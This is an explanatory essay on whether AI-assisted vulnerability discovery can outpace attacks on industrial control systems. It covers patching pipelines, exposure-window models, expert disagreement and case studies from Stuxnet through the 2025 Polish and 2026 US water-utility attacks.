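# Whether AI-assisted vulnerability discovery can keep pace with attacks on critical infrastructure software

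## How control systems work and how a software flaw gets fixed

AI-assisted vulnerability discovery uses AI systems to search software for mistakes that an attacker could exploit. Most security practice developed when such mistakes were hard to find, so finding one counted as a gain. Faghani (2026) argues in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* that AI may overturn this. If tools find mistakes faster than organisations can check them and write and install fixes, security depends on the capacity to repair rather than the capacity to search.

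The problem is hardest in critical infrastructure, such as the power grids, water works and factories a country depends on. These run on operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and turbines. An industrial control system (ICS) is a type of OT made up of the controllers, operator screens and networks that run an industrial process.

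### A pumping station

In a simple water system, a station pumps water up to a tank on a hill, and the water runs down from there to a town. A sensor in the tank measures the water level and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and switches equipment. Engineers have loaded the PLC with a short program and two set points, such as two metres, below which the pump starts, and four metres, at which it stops. The PLC compares each reading with the set points and switches the pump's motor on or off. This changes the water level and therefore the next reading, and the cycle repeats with no person involved. Stouffer, Pease and colleagues (2023), in *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, the standard reference from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, call this a control loop and give cycle times from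 milliseconds to minutes.

Operators use a screen that shows the water level and the state of the pump and lets them change a set point or run the pump by hand. A utility with many stations puts its main screens in a control centre, where a server collects readings from each site over radio, telephone or cable. The office network handles email and billing and plays no part in moving water, but many companies have connected it to the control network so that managers can see production figures and engineers can work remotely. An intruder who gets into the office network may be able to use the same connection to reach the pumps.

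Water utilities also use PLCs to dose chemicals and raise alarms, according to *Exploitation of Unitronics PLCs used in Water and Wastewater Systems* (2023), an alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA issued the alert after intruders got into a PLC at a US water facility. The water authority took the system offline and switched to manual operation, and CISA knew of no risk to the town's water. A pumping station can therefore run without its computers if someone is there to operate it.

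Office IT components last three to five years, and staff restart one if it misbehaves. Stouffer and colleagues estimate that OT components usually last 10 to 15 years and note that a whole system can last more than 20. Many industrial processes run continuously, so operators plan a shutdown days or weeks ahead. Office IT staff usually worry first about the secrecy and accuracy of data, whereas plant operators put safety first, availability second and secrecy last. Their priorities differ because a crashed mail server only delays the mail, while a PLC that leaves the pump off lets the tank run dry.

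Many older controllers lack password protection or encryption, and some don't have enough memory to add them. Engineers call a device insecure by design if its makers built it without authentication, a check on who is giving a command, so that it carries out commands from anyone who can reach it. Searching for coding errors does little to protect such a device, because an intruder can misuse it through its intended functions.

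### From discovery to installation

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software or its design that lets someone do something they should not be able to do. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses one. Some official definitions are broader. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), written with the US National Security Agency and Japanese, Dutch and British agencies, also counts weak configuration as a vulnerability. The narrower definition separates mistakes a developer can repair from problems only the plant's owner can fix, such as a password that nobody changed.

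Suppose the station's PLC contains an open-source library that decodes network messages, and a flaw in the library lets a malformed message stop the controller. Anyone can read and reuse open-source code. Volunteers often maintain it, as CISA (2023) points out in *Improving Security of Open Source Software in Operational Technology and Industrial Control Systems*, and vendors commonly build it into closed products. The people who can fix this library probably don't know that the pumping station uses it.

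*Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, lists six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment. When the flaw is in a library inside a controller, remediation has to happen twice, once in the library and again in the controller's own software.

The finder, who may be a researcher running an AI tool, triages the flaw by checking whether it is real and how serious it is, then reports it to the library's maintainers. In coordinated disclosure, the details stay private until a fix is released or a deadline passes. If the finder gets no answer, or several companies share the flaw, a coordinator can step in, as CISA does for industrial control systems. The maintainers then triage the report themselves because, as CERT/CC notes, each recipient may need to validate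 it independently.

A flood of reports affects this checking step first. In Faghani's model, triage quality falls once reports exceed the capacity to check them, so dangerous flaws wait behind trivial ones. When reports reach twice capacity and the model's sensitivity parameter is set to one, quality halves and each waiting flaw adds twice as much to the exposure. The formula is an assumption that Faghani did not fit to any maintainer's records, but the mechanism is plausible.

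If the flaw is real, the maintainers write an upstream fix, a repair made in the original software project before product vendors and operators take it up. They publish it in a new numbered version of the library, normally with a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. CISA's disclosure guide warns against silent fixes, which developers ship without mentioning the flaw, because users are far less likely to install them. The *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects*, from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), calls for public disclosure even when a maintainer found the flaw, though attackers can read the announcement too.

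The repair has not yet reached the pumping station. The PLC's vendor must first notice that its product contains the library. CISA's fact sheet describes this as difficult because vendors build in open-source code in so many different ways. A software bill of materials, which lists a product's components, helps. The vendor then builds a new version of the controller's software with the repaired library, tests it and offers it to customers. The utility's engineers test it again, on offline equipment if they have any, because a patch can disable some of a control application's functions. They install it during a planned shutdown, often long after the vendor's release.

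Before the flaw is fixed, the utility can apply a compensating control, a protection that reduces the risk in the meantime, such as cutting the PLC off from the internet. Vendors give limited help with these controls. In *I Can't Patch My OT Systems!*, Huff, Gandu and Novák (2025) reviewed the nearly 1,400 entries in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers have used, and found specific, usable alternatives to patching for about 13% of them.

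### Two clocks

Two lengths of time decide whether the flaw is a danger to a given plant. Call D the time from discovery until the plant has installed a fix or blocked the route to the flaw. Call A the time from the same moment until an attacker has a working exploit. The exposure window is the time during which attackers can use the flaw and the operator has done neither:

exposure window = D − A, or zero if A is longer than D.

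Faghani uses essentially this formula, but divides A by a speed-up factor to represent the help that attackers get from AI. The table shows a timetable for the pumping station's flaw, in which all the figures are invented.

| Stage | Who acts | Days taken (invented) | Day reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery, first triage and report | Finder | 10 | 10 |
| Second triage | Library maintainers | 10 | 20 |
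| Upstream fix and numbered release | Library maintainers | 10 | 30 |
| New controller software, built and tested | PLC vendor | 60 | 90 |
| Testing for the plant | Utility's engineers | 30 | 120 |
| Wait for a shutdown, then installation | Utility's operators and engineers | 60 | 180 |

D is 180 days. If an attacker has a working exploit on day 60, A is 60 and the window is 120 days. The upstream fix was ready on day 30 but did not protect the station. If the utility had put the PLC behind a firewall on day 45, and that had closed the only route to the flaw, D would have been 45 and the window zero.

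In this example a defender finds the flaw first, but an attacker could, so both clocks should start when anyone discovers the flaw. A flaw unknown to those who could fix it is a zero-day, and if attackers hold one, D includes all the time before a defender notices. Faster searching clearly helps defenders here. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) uses a queueing model in which each side finds a given flaw after a random delay. The chance that attackers find it first is their discovery rate divided by the sum of both rates. If defenders search three times as fast as attackers, attackers still find a quarter of flaws first, and if defenders search nine times as fast, attackers find a tenth first.

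The formula also limits how much attackers can gain by getting faster. A cannot fall below zero, so in the example the window can grow from 120 days to at most 180, and after that only D can change it. An exploit for one model of PLC may work at every station that has the same flaw and leaves a route open. Because D differs from plant to plant, a vendor whose customers have a short average D can still have some that are very exposed.

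### Three meanings of "keep pace"

The claim that defenders are keeping pace with attackers may mean that they fix as many flaws each month as are found, that the exposure window is shrinking, or that disruptive attacks are not increasing. People who rely on a water system care about the last of these.

Monthly counts are the easiest of these figures to collect. According to Faghani, the backlog stays stable over the long run only if genuine findings arrive more slowly than the organisation can repair them. If 10 arrive each month and the organisation can repair 50, discovery can speed up nearly fivefold before the backlog starts to grow for good. Some of the increase in findings may be temporary, because a new tool first works through old flaws that earlier searches missed, and only the flaws that programmers keep adding provide a lasting supply.

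The window can grow even when plants install as many fixes each month as they learn of flaws. In the invented example, where D is 180 days and A is 60, suppose plants using this PLC learn of 10 flaws and install 10 fixes a month. AI tools then raise the findings to 40 a month. Everyone along the chain adds staff and tools, and after six months, once the first of the larger batches has come through, plants install 40 fixes a month. But each fix still takes 180 days to arrive, and attackers, who also have AI, now need only 30 days to produce an exploit. The window has grown from 120 days to 150.

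The number of flaws open to attack at any one time grows even faster. It equals the monthly arrivals multiplied by the months each flaw stays open, so it rises from 10 × 4 = 40 to 40 × 5 = 200. The danger grows by less than this, because the extra flaws were already in the software and attackers might have found some of them anyway. How much less depends on how many they would have found, which is hard to know.

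While D exceeds A, faster repair shrinks the window only if D falls by more days than A does. If D falls from 180 days to 150 while A falls from 60 to 10, the window grows from 120 days to 140.

Cosandal and colleagues prove a more extreme version. In their model, a team can patch flaws faster than new ones arise, so the backlog cannot grow without limit. But attackers draw in more attackers, so the number working on each unpatched flaw grows exponentially. The expected number of attacks per flaw stays finite only if this growth is slower than both the defenders' rate of discovery and their spare patching capacity, which is the patching rate minus the rate at which new flaws arise. Otherwise, the few flaws that wait longest collect so many attacks that the average is infinite. In one numerical example, they multiply both sides' AI capabilities by the same factor. Patching still outpaces new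 flaws, but the expected number of attacks becomes infinite because attacker growth overtakes discovery.

No real flaw attracts attackers without end, and in the alternative model, where interest fades with time, the expected number stays finite. The infinite result therefore comes from the growth assumption. The slowest repairs have a large influence even without that assumption, and real repair times may well increase it. *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing* (2026) reports that flaws arrive in bursts, backlogs are long, and a minority of repairs take far longer than the rest, which a monthly average hides.

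The number of disruptive attacks can change independently of the other two measures. An attacker may hold a working exploit for months and never use it, so a wide window doesn't always lead to an attack. Attacks may also increase while every window shrinks, if intruders get in without exploiting a software flaw. In the 2023 water case, CISA thought the intruders probably got in through poor password security on a PLC exposed to the internet. The utility lost its automation for a time but, as far as CISA knew, not its water supply, so the number of attacks also depends on what counts as disruptive.

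## Three views on whether defenders can keep pace

Security specialists broadly agree that AI has made flaws easier to find. They disagree about what this means for a power grid or a waterworks, partly because they measure different things. Optimists look at the number of flaws left in the code and expect it to fall. Many people who work on industrial systems look at the exposure window and expect it to grow. Others look at how intruders get into plants and doubt that new flaws matter much. Most of those arguing in public work for companies that sell AI models or security products, and several of these companies are partners.

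### Defenders can pull ahead

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, made a case for long-run optimism in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually skilled at finding and exploiting flaws. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compare such models to fuzzers, programs that feed other software huge numbers of random inputs to find ones that crash it. When fuzzers came into wide use, people feared they would help attackers find more flaws. They did, but developers now rely on them too, and the OSS-Fuzz project uses them to check important open-source code. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to follow the same course, because defenders will direct their resources more efficiently and fix flaws before new code ships.

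The comparison with fuzzers holds better for finding flaws than for exploiting them. A fuzzer reports a crash, but someone still has to work out whether an attacker could use it. Mythos Preview could often write the exploit as well, and Carlini and colleagues attribute this ability to the same improvements that made it better at writing fixes.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, argues in *The zero-days are numbered* that cheap discovery should favour defenders. Automated tools used to miss some flaws that a skilled person could find by reading the code. An attacker needed only one such flaw and could spend months of expert work finding it. Defenders couldn't afford the same work on every part of the browser, so they settled for making attacks very expensive. If a model can find whatever an expert can, months of expert work no longer give the attacker a flaw that defenders are unlikely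 to find. Mozilla's developers tried an early version of Mythos Preview on Firefox and fixed 271 flaws in one release. They saw none that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, and concluded that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can now find them all.

Every program has a finite number of flaws, but whether defenders can keep pace depends on how quickly developers remove flaws compared with how quickly they add them. In an invented example, a program contains 1,000 flaws, and each year its developers find and fix a tenth of them and add 100 new ones, so the total stays the same. AI tools then help them find and fix half the flaws each year. They fix 500 in the first year, 300 in the second, 200 in the third and 150 in the fourth, and the number eventually settles back at 100 a year, with about 200 flaws in the program. If the developers also scan new code before releasing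 it and so add only 20 flaws a year, the total falls towards 40.

In this view, if defenders succeed, vulnerability discoveries would surge and then decline. Tony Anscombe of the security software company ESET described such a peak after Black Hat, a large security conference, in August 2026. In WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026*, he reasons that AI tools could eventually check all old software, while developers use the same tools to fix vulnerabilities in new software before release. He admits that this may be "misplaced optimism".

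A decline in discoveries could also be misleading, because the tool may have reached its limits while the code still contains flaws that a better tool would find. A team from Arizona State University told the same conference that it had roughly tripled the number of flaws it found in the core of the Linux operating system by changing its models' workflow and training. Mozilla warns that if programmers use AI to write code too complicated for people to understand, flaws may become harder to find at least as fast as the tools improve.

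Developers have a further advantage because they know their own products. Dragos, which sells monitoring software for industrial networks, used Mythos Preview to search its own code for vulnerabilities. Dragos' *Refuted by Default* calls the company's edge a "home-field advantage". Its engineers have the source code, design documents and test systems, while an outsider works from the finished software, public documents and guesswork. This argument is weaker for the open-source libraries inside many controllers, because attackers can read that source code too.

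Optimists also argue that a developer repairs a flaw once and everyone who installs the repair benefits. In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) accepts Mozilla's conclusion with a condition. He writes that AI favours defenders if they can patch flaws and get the patches to users quickly. Mozilla can do this because it writes Firefox and sends updates straight to people's browsers, but the company that makes a pumping station's PLC usually can't. Even if the latest version of a library contains 200 flaws instead of 1,000, a controller running a ten-year-old copy still has the old ones, many of which are now public.

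Anthropic has a commercial interest in this view because it sells access to a later model through a security product, as it announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Mozilla collaborated with Anthropic and had early access to Mythos Preview. Schneier's support is harder to attribute to loyalty. When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations Mythos Preview for defensive work, he called it "very much a PR play" in *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*.

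### Finding outruns fixing

The pessimists start from Schneier's condition. In *AI Sped Discovery, Not Delivery*, Agarwal, an engineer at the data security company Rubrik, describes two cases from 2026 involving open-source code used in hospital imaging and electrical substations. AI-assisted review found the flaws, and the maintainers began writing fixes within a day of receiving the reports. The public warnings came seven and eleven weeks after the fixes began to appear, and one project never issued a numbered release that product vendors could adopt. Agarwal concludes that AI had shortened only the steps up to the fix.

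Faghani's model puts the first bottleneck earlier, at triage. The reports in Agarwal's cases avoided it because other models had challenged the findings and people had reviewed them before the maintainers saw them. The reports also gave the exact lines of code and a way to reproduce each flaw. Anthropic has met the triage bottleneck. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on its programme, the company names people's capacity to check, report and repair flaws as the limit, and says that some maintainers asked it to slow down. The two accounts are compatible because Anthropic was scanning more than a thousand projects, many of them short of staff, while Agarwal followed two whose maintainers responded at once. Two cases can't show how common the later delay is, but they show that it can happen even with good reports and willing maintainers.

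The delay after a fix can be dangerous because open-source developers often make their repairs in public. An attacker who reads the changed code may work out the flaw in the old version before the official warning appears. The attacker can then develop an exploit sooner, even though the plant will not install the fix any earlier.

Infrastructure gets patched last. Agarwal points out that most hospitals and utilities can't rebuild the products they bought, so they have to wait for the vendor and sometimes for a technician to visit. Power Magazine adds that substations and generating plants also have to wait for regulatory approval. In *Zero-Days at AI Speed*, Nozomi Networks, another supplier of industrial network monitoring, defends the slow testing because an untested patch can cause the outage it was meant to prevent.

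Nozomi Networks still rejects the old habit of patching rarely, which it says was defensible only while control systems were cut off from other networks and exploits took weeks to develop. It recommends "virtual patching", in which a firewall or sensor blocks attempts to exploit a device that the plant can't yet patch. It also proposes measuring how long a plant takes, after learning of a flaw, to install a patch or verify a compensating control. This is close to D, the defenders' time in the previous section's formula, except that D starts at discovery. Nozomi Networks sells the monitoring and protection that it recommends.

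The company's experience suggests that AI can speed up some of the later work as well. When AI helped its researchers find flaws faster than they could handle them responsibly, the company built AI tools to check findings and prepare reports, which cut the hours spent on each flaw by about 60%. All of this was desk work, so the gain is much smaller for a utility that can shut down a pump for patching only twice a year.

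Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, wrote in August 2026 that there "won't be enough time to patch critical infrastructure". In October, after several serious flaws became public within days, Clinton urged security leaders to ask their boards for help, "not for ai, for the basics", and said they needed to hold on for about 18 months. ABC News' *A 'code red' for cybersecurity?* (2026) quotes both posts. Kitson's *Anthropic warns of growing cyber threat as AI discovers software vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that Clinton also advised organisations to block outside access to their most sensitive networks.

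Anthropic is optimistic about the long run but worried about the interim, which it describes as a period when people find flaws quickly and patch them slowly. Carlini and colleagues expect defence to dominate eventually but call the transition "fraught". The interim won't end everywhere at once, because OT components stay in service for so long. If plants replace their equipment evenly over 12 years, only about an eighth of it will be new after 18 months. The rest will be safer only if operators have patched it or cut it off from attackers. Nozomi Networks is less hopeful than Anthropic about the gap between discovery and response. It calls the gap structural and doesn't expect better tools alone to close it.

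Anthropic and the OT security firms do business together, so the fact that they agree is weaker evidence than it may seem. Nozomi Networks joined Project Glasswing in July 2026 (Willing, 2026, *Nozomi Networks Joins Anthropic's Project Glasswing*). In October, Anthropic named Dragos, Nozomi Networks and the controller maker Rockwell Automation among its partners in a new infrastructure programme (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic rolls out program for 'long-term commitment' to secure critical infrastructure*). Alarm about unpatched flaws also helps to sell the tools that find them and the products that guard against them.

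### Attackers may not need a new flaw

Some security specialists consider the race to find and fix new flaws secondary to the problem of controllers that are insecure by design or still have their default passwords.

BlastWave (2026) states the design argument most plainly. Decades ago, engineers built industrial controllers to be available, predictable and safe. They assumed the equipment would be physically isolated and used only by trusted colleagues, so they gave it minimal authentication. BlastWave calls the result "architectural inheritance" rather than negligence, and says it was a crisis before Mythos Preview appeared. The company, which sells protection for OT networks, wants those networks to be invisible to attackers.

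The US agencies' findings support part of this view. In the 2023 water case, CISA suspected poor password security. swIDch's *How Claude Mythos democratises industrial cyber attacks* describes a more recent advisory from CISA and the FBI about attacks on internet-facing PLCs. Dispel (2026), which sells secure remote access, describes CISA advice on an Iranian campaign in which attackers used valid credentials. Both are vendors' summaries, so they carry less weight than CISA's own alert. An intruder who reaches an exposed device may also exploit a flaw in it, so exposure and software flaws aren't always separate causes. CISA also takes software flaws seriously, since it coordinates their disclosure and keeps a catalogue of those that attackers have used.

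Dragos doesn't fit neatly into this camp either. It makes the optimists' argument about the advantage of knowing one's own code. When it joined Project Glasswing, it also described AI flaw-finding as a new tool for its established research and incident response, "not a substitute for it".

Dragos points out a weakness in guarding old controllers instead of repairing them. Security products are software too, and a defect in one can let an attacker through a plant's defences. Agarwal gives an example from 2025, when attackers were exploiting a flaw in Ivanti network appliances weeks before the official warning, probably after studying a routine-looking update. A plant that puts its controllers behind a gateway still has to patch the gateway, but it has far fewer gateways than controllers, and the pumps can often keep running while engineers patch a gateway.

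Early figures on AI-found flaws fit the view that most new flaws never matter to attackers. The security company VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited about 1% of the AI-found flaws disclosed in the first half of 2026, roughly the same share as for all flaws, CyberScoop reported. This suggests that any one flaw is unlikely to be exploited, but if AI greatly increases the number disclosed and the share stays the same, attackers will exploit more flaws overall.

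AI could also help intruders who don't exploit any flaws. swIDch argues that a model could quickly learn from manuals how to operate the software that engineers use to program controllers, so an attacker would need less expertise. If so, attacks could increase even while developers remove flaws from their code. This makes closing exposed routes more urgent.

Anthropic accepts much of this. In the announcement that Johnson covered, the company wrote that critical infrastructure is "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix", though it believes AI can help find and repair weaknesses. BlastWave or Dispel might give the same advice as Clinton, to return to basics and block outside access. The remaining disagreement is about priorities, especially whether a utility with little money should spend it on patching faster or on closing the routes to its controllers.

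### What would settle the disagreement

The importance of the other questions depends on whether attacks need software flaws. If investigators found that most disruptive attacks on plants began with an exploit for an unpatched flaw, BlastWave's position would be weaker. If most began with a weak password or an exposed device, Mozilla's success with Firefox would be relevant to only a small part of the problem. However, past attacks may be a poor guide to future ones, because intruders who can log in have little reason to spend effort on an exploit. We would learn more from attacks on plants that had already fixed these easily exploited weaknesses.

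It is also unclear how well AI tools work on industrial code. Dragos says most AI flaw-finding has been built and tested on IT systems, and Nozomi Networks' *AI Just Changed Vulnerability Discovery Forever* calls for efforts that include OT from the start. The optimists' case would be much stronger if controller makers used AI to clear flaws from their own products, as Mozilla did. It would be weaker if the tools kept missing flaws that people later found by hand, or if attackers learned to use AI on controllers before the makers did. The last is a realistic worry, because a report covered in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) showed that Claude could help attackers plan attacks on PLCs that water utilities use.

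To tell whether reports become fixes, we need to know what share of confirmed reports lead to a numbered release and how long this takes, not just how many flaws are found or reported. Johnson reports that Anthropic's long-term goal is to automate most triage and patching. If backlogs shrink while reports keep rising, there will be less reason to worry that maintainers will be overwhelmed. If backlogs grow even where maintainers have good AI tools, optimists can no longer assume that easier discovery leads to safer code. Results may differ between companies and volunteers, since Anthropic found that businesses using its tools patched faster than open-source projects, largely because the businesses were repairing their own code.

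Agarwal and Nozomi Networks expect plants to install fixes late even when vendors release them promptly. They would have reason to reconsider if the time between release and installation fell sharply, both on average and at the slowest plants. If that time barely changed while developers produced fixes much faster, the optimists would be right about browsers but not about pumping stations. The figures need to separate controllers from office computers, whose quick automatic updates would otherwise hide the delay.

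The optimists' view also depends on defenders having better tools than attackers for long enough to repair the old flaws. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview at first to give defenders this head start, but by May 2026 it expected other companies to develop equally capable models soon. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) mentions an attack on US water systems that apparently used an AI-generated script, but one attack isn't enough to tell which side has gained more. If exploits kept appearing sooner while plants took as long as ever to install fixes, that would favour the pessimists. Evidence would favour Carlini and colleagues if defenders had clearly better models for a long period and used them to clear old flaws. Neither result would matter much to a plant whose controllers accept commands from anyone on the internet, because attackers don't need a software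 flaw to control it.

The last dispute is over how far other protections can replace patches. Nozomi Networks recommends virtual patching but says it doesn't replace the real fix. If well-isolated plants ran old, unpatched controllers for years without disruption, even while attackers were trying to get in, that would weaken Nozomi's case for speed and strengthen BlastWave's case for hiding the network. Repeated break-ins through flaws in firewalls and remote-access products would have the opposite effect, and would also make it more valuable to search those products for flaws with AI. Even effective protections help only if operators know which to use, and Huff and colleagues found that vendors seldom tell them.

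## Whether attacks on control systems depend on software flaws

Finding software flaws faster will prevent few attacks if most intruders log in with a password nobody changed. The public record is small enough to check case by case. Nine of the best-documented attacks since 2010 disturbed an industrial process or the equipment that controls it. In two more cases, both from 2026, attackers with AI tools took an interest in control systems, but investigators reported no physical effect.

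These cases involve four kinds of weakness: zero-days, known flaws that the plant hadn't patched, stolen or default passwords, and equipment that was insecure by design. Many attacks combine several of these, because an intruder has to reach the control network and then make the equipment do something harmful. A patch may block only one of these steps.

### From Stuxnet to Lviv

In June 2010, a Belarusian antivirus company discovered Stuxnet, malicious software that had attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It changed the speed of the plant's centrifuges while showing operators normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, a US research group, estimated that it may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Stuxnet used four Windows flaws that had no patch at the time, another that Microsoft had patched in 2008, and a password that Siemens had built into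 its industrial software. Once it reached an engineer's computer, it could reprogram the PLCs, which didn't check where their new instructions came from.

Installing every available patch would have closed only one of the ways Stuxnet spread. The case still gives some support to optimists about AI-assisted discovery, because Microsoft could have fixed the four other Windows flaws if it had known of them. But publication didn't guarantee a fix, since a security magazine had described one of the four in 2009 and Microsoft fixed it only after Stuxnet was discovered.

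Attackers blacked out part of Ukraine on 23 December 2015 without needing a zero-day. They sent employees of electricity companies documents that ran malicious code if the reader agreed to enable it. They then collected passwords, used them to log in to the control networks as staff, and opened circuit breakers from the operators' screens. About 225,000 customers of three companies lost power for several hours, until engineers drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. As far as investigators know, faster patching would not have prevented the attack.

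A year later, attackers switched off a transmission substation near Kyiv and cut about a fifth of the city's power for roughly an hour. Their software sent commands in the grid's own communication protocols, which did not verify who sent them. It also contained a component meant to disable protective relays, the devices that disconnect equipment when the current becomes dangerous. This component relied on a flaw that Siemens had patched in 2015, but a programming mistake made it fail. Dragos later argued that the attackers wanted engineers to restore the power while the relays were disabled, which could have damaged equipment. Patching the relays would not have prevented the blackout, but it might have prevented that damage if the attackers had not made the programming mistake.

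The 2017 Triton attack reached the safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant, which are separate computers that shut a process down when, for example, the pressure gets too high. The attackers tried to take control of them, but the controllers detected a fault and stopped the plant in June and again in August. Schneider Electric, which made the controllers, confirmed that the attackers had used a previously unknown flaw in them. However, someone had also left the controllers' physical key in the position that allows reprogramming, and the controllers accepted commands without authentication. The attack would probably have failed despite the flaw if the key had been in its normal running position.

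The 2023 intrusion at a US water facility, described earlier, was part of a larger campaign. A group that US agencies link to Iran's Revolutionary Guards got into at least 75 Unitronics PLCs and replaced their programs, according to the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026). American University, citing CISA, notes that some utilities still used the manufacturer's default password.

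The Unitronics case also shows how much a count of flaws depends on the definition of a flaw. The default password received its own CVE, although it was not a coding mistake, and Unitronics then released an update that made customers change it. An earlier update could have stopped many of the intrusions. But nobody needed AI to discover the problem, because anyone could find the password in the manufacturer's documents.

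In January 2024, attackers left more than 600 apartment buildings in the Ukrainian city of Lviv without heating for almost two days in freezing weather. Dragos, which named the malicious software FrostyGoop, found that it sent commands to heating controllers through a protocol that has no authentication. The controllers took false measurements, and the system pumped out cold water. FrostyGoop needed no flaw in the controllers. The attackers may have entered the network months earlier through a flaw in an internet-facing router, but investigators couldn't establish which flaw. Patching the router might have kept them out, but patching the controllers wouldn't have helped unless the patch added authentication.

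### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, two plants that produce both heat and electricity, and a manufacturing company. It was the first cyberattack on Poland's energy sector with a purely destructive aim, according to the *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) by CERT Polska, one of the country's national incident response teams. CERT Polska's investigations give the most detailed public account of any recent case.

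At the farms, the attackers disabled the controllers that connect each site to the grid operator. The operator could no longer monitor or command the farms, but they kept generating electricity. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* concludes that the attackers' level of access also created a risk that generation would stop. Even the loss of all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid that day.

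Most of the damage at the farms depended on default passwords. The attackers used them on controllers, protective relays and the devices that carry messages between old and new equipment. If installers had followed the manufacturer's recommendations, the relays would have disabled their default account automatically. The attackers also logged in to operator screens' computers that still had the password set at installation, and destroyed their data. If someone had chosen a different password, the attackers tried and failed to break it, and did no damage to that computer.

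How the attackers reached this equipment is less clear. Every farm had a firewall that accepted logins from the internet with only a password. Some of the firewalls had also contained serious known flaws in the past, some for long periods. The attackers reset all of the firewalls to factory settings on the day of the attack, which erased much of the evidence. They may have exploited a flaw, or stolen one password and used it at many sites, since companies in the industry often reuse passwords.

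One protection at the farms would have worked only with both a change of settings and a patch. Some controllers could check whether a software update was genuine, but nobody had switched the feature on. Even with it on, the attackers could have bypassed it through a known flaw, which the manufacturer had fixed in a later version.

The attack on the manufacturing company shows why flaws and stolen passwords are hard to separate. Its firewall had been vulnerable in the past, and someone had stolen the firewall's configuration and published it on a criminal forum. If the thief used the flaw, an early patch would have prevented the theft. A later patch would have fixed the flaw, but any stolen passwords would have kept working until someone changed them. Changing them might also have come too late, because the attackers altered the firewall to keep their access after a password change.

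At the larger heat and power plant, which serves nearly half a million customers, the attackers logged in through accounts that needed only a password. They tried to wipe the company's computers, but security software stopped the wiping program after it had started on more than 100 machines.

At the smaller plant, which supplies heat to about 50,000 people, the attackers stopped a steam turbine and the system that treats water for the plant's own use. Operators soon restored both, and customers lost neither heat nor electricity. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces the attack to a wind farm. The attackers crossed from the farm to the plant through a private mobile network that the grid operator used to communicate with its equipment. The network's configuration let any device on it contact any other, and a controller at the heat plant still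 had its default password.

The company that installed the wind farm's mobile router had replaced the default password, but the attackers logged in anyway. CERT Polska couldn't determine whether they had stolen the new password or exploited a flaw in the router.

### Exposed controllers in the United States

In April 2026, US agencies issued advisory AA26-097A about attacks they attribute to a group affiliated with Iran. Since at least March, the group had been disrupting programmable logic controllers (PLCs) at local governments, water utilities and energy companies. Its first known targets were controllers made by Rockwell Automation, but a July update to the advisory adds Schneider Electric and Siemens. The attackers used the manufacturers' own engineering software to connect to controllers that were poorly configured and open to the internet.

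In a few cases, the attacks disrupted operations and caused financial losses. The attackers changed or deleted parts of the controllers' programs and falsified the data on operators' screens. Some changes disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns, so a process could have become unsafe without anyone noticing. At one site, the FBI found that the attackers had left most of the program working but overridden the instructions that kept the process within safe limits. Such changes are more worrying than a stopped pump because operators may not realise they need to take over by hand.

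A software flaw may have contributed too. A month before the advisory, CISA added a Rockwell flaw to its catalogue of exploited flaws. Rockwell had disclosed it in 2021, but attacks using it had only just come to light, according to SecurityWeek's *Rockwell Vulnerability Allowing Remote ICS Hacking Exploited in Attacks*. In *Coordinated "cyberattack" on Minnesota water utilities*, a post on the security company Tenable's forum, snarang connects the catalogue entry with the Iranian campaign but notes that the advisory doesn't name the flaw.

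The flaw in how Rockwell's controllers recognise the company's own engineering software does little to support the case for faster discovery. Three research teams had found it independently by 2021, but Rockwell Automation's *CVE-2021-22681* (2021) says that no patch can correct it. Customers have to rely on other protections, such as an added layer of authentication. The flaw resembles insecure design more than a coding mistake.

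A second wave of attacks began hitting US water utilities in late July 2026. By 30 July, utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents, according to *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), by the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency. The attackers locked utilities out of their controllers by changing the controllers' network addresses and passwords. In some cases they switched on password protection, which suggests those controllers had been running without it. At least one organisation also found changes to its controllers' programs.

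Attackers targeted more than 30 water systems in Minnesota, including the one in Braham. Workers there found that the pump at the treatment plant had stopped, and the town asked its roughly 1,700 residents to save water while it drew on a tank. OPB's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front in the Iran war?* (2026) reports that workers restored the flow within a couple of hours by running the pump manually. US intelligence agencies think Iran was probably responsible, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026).

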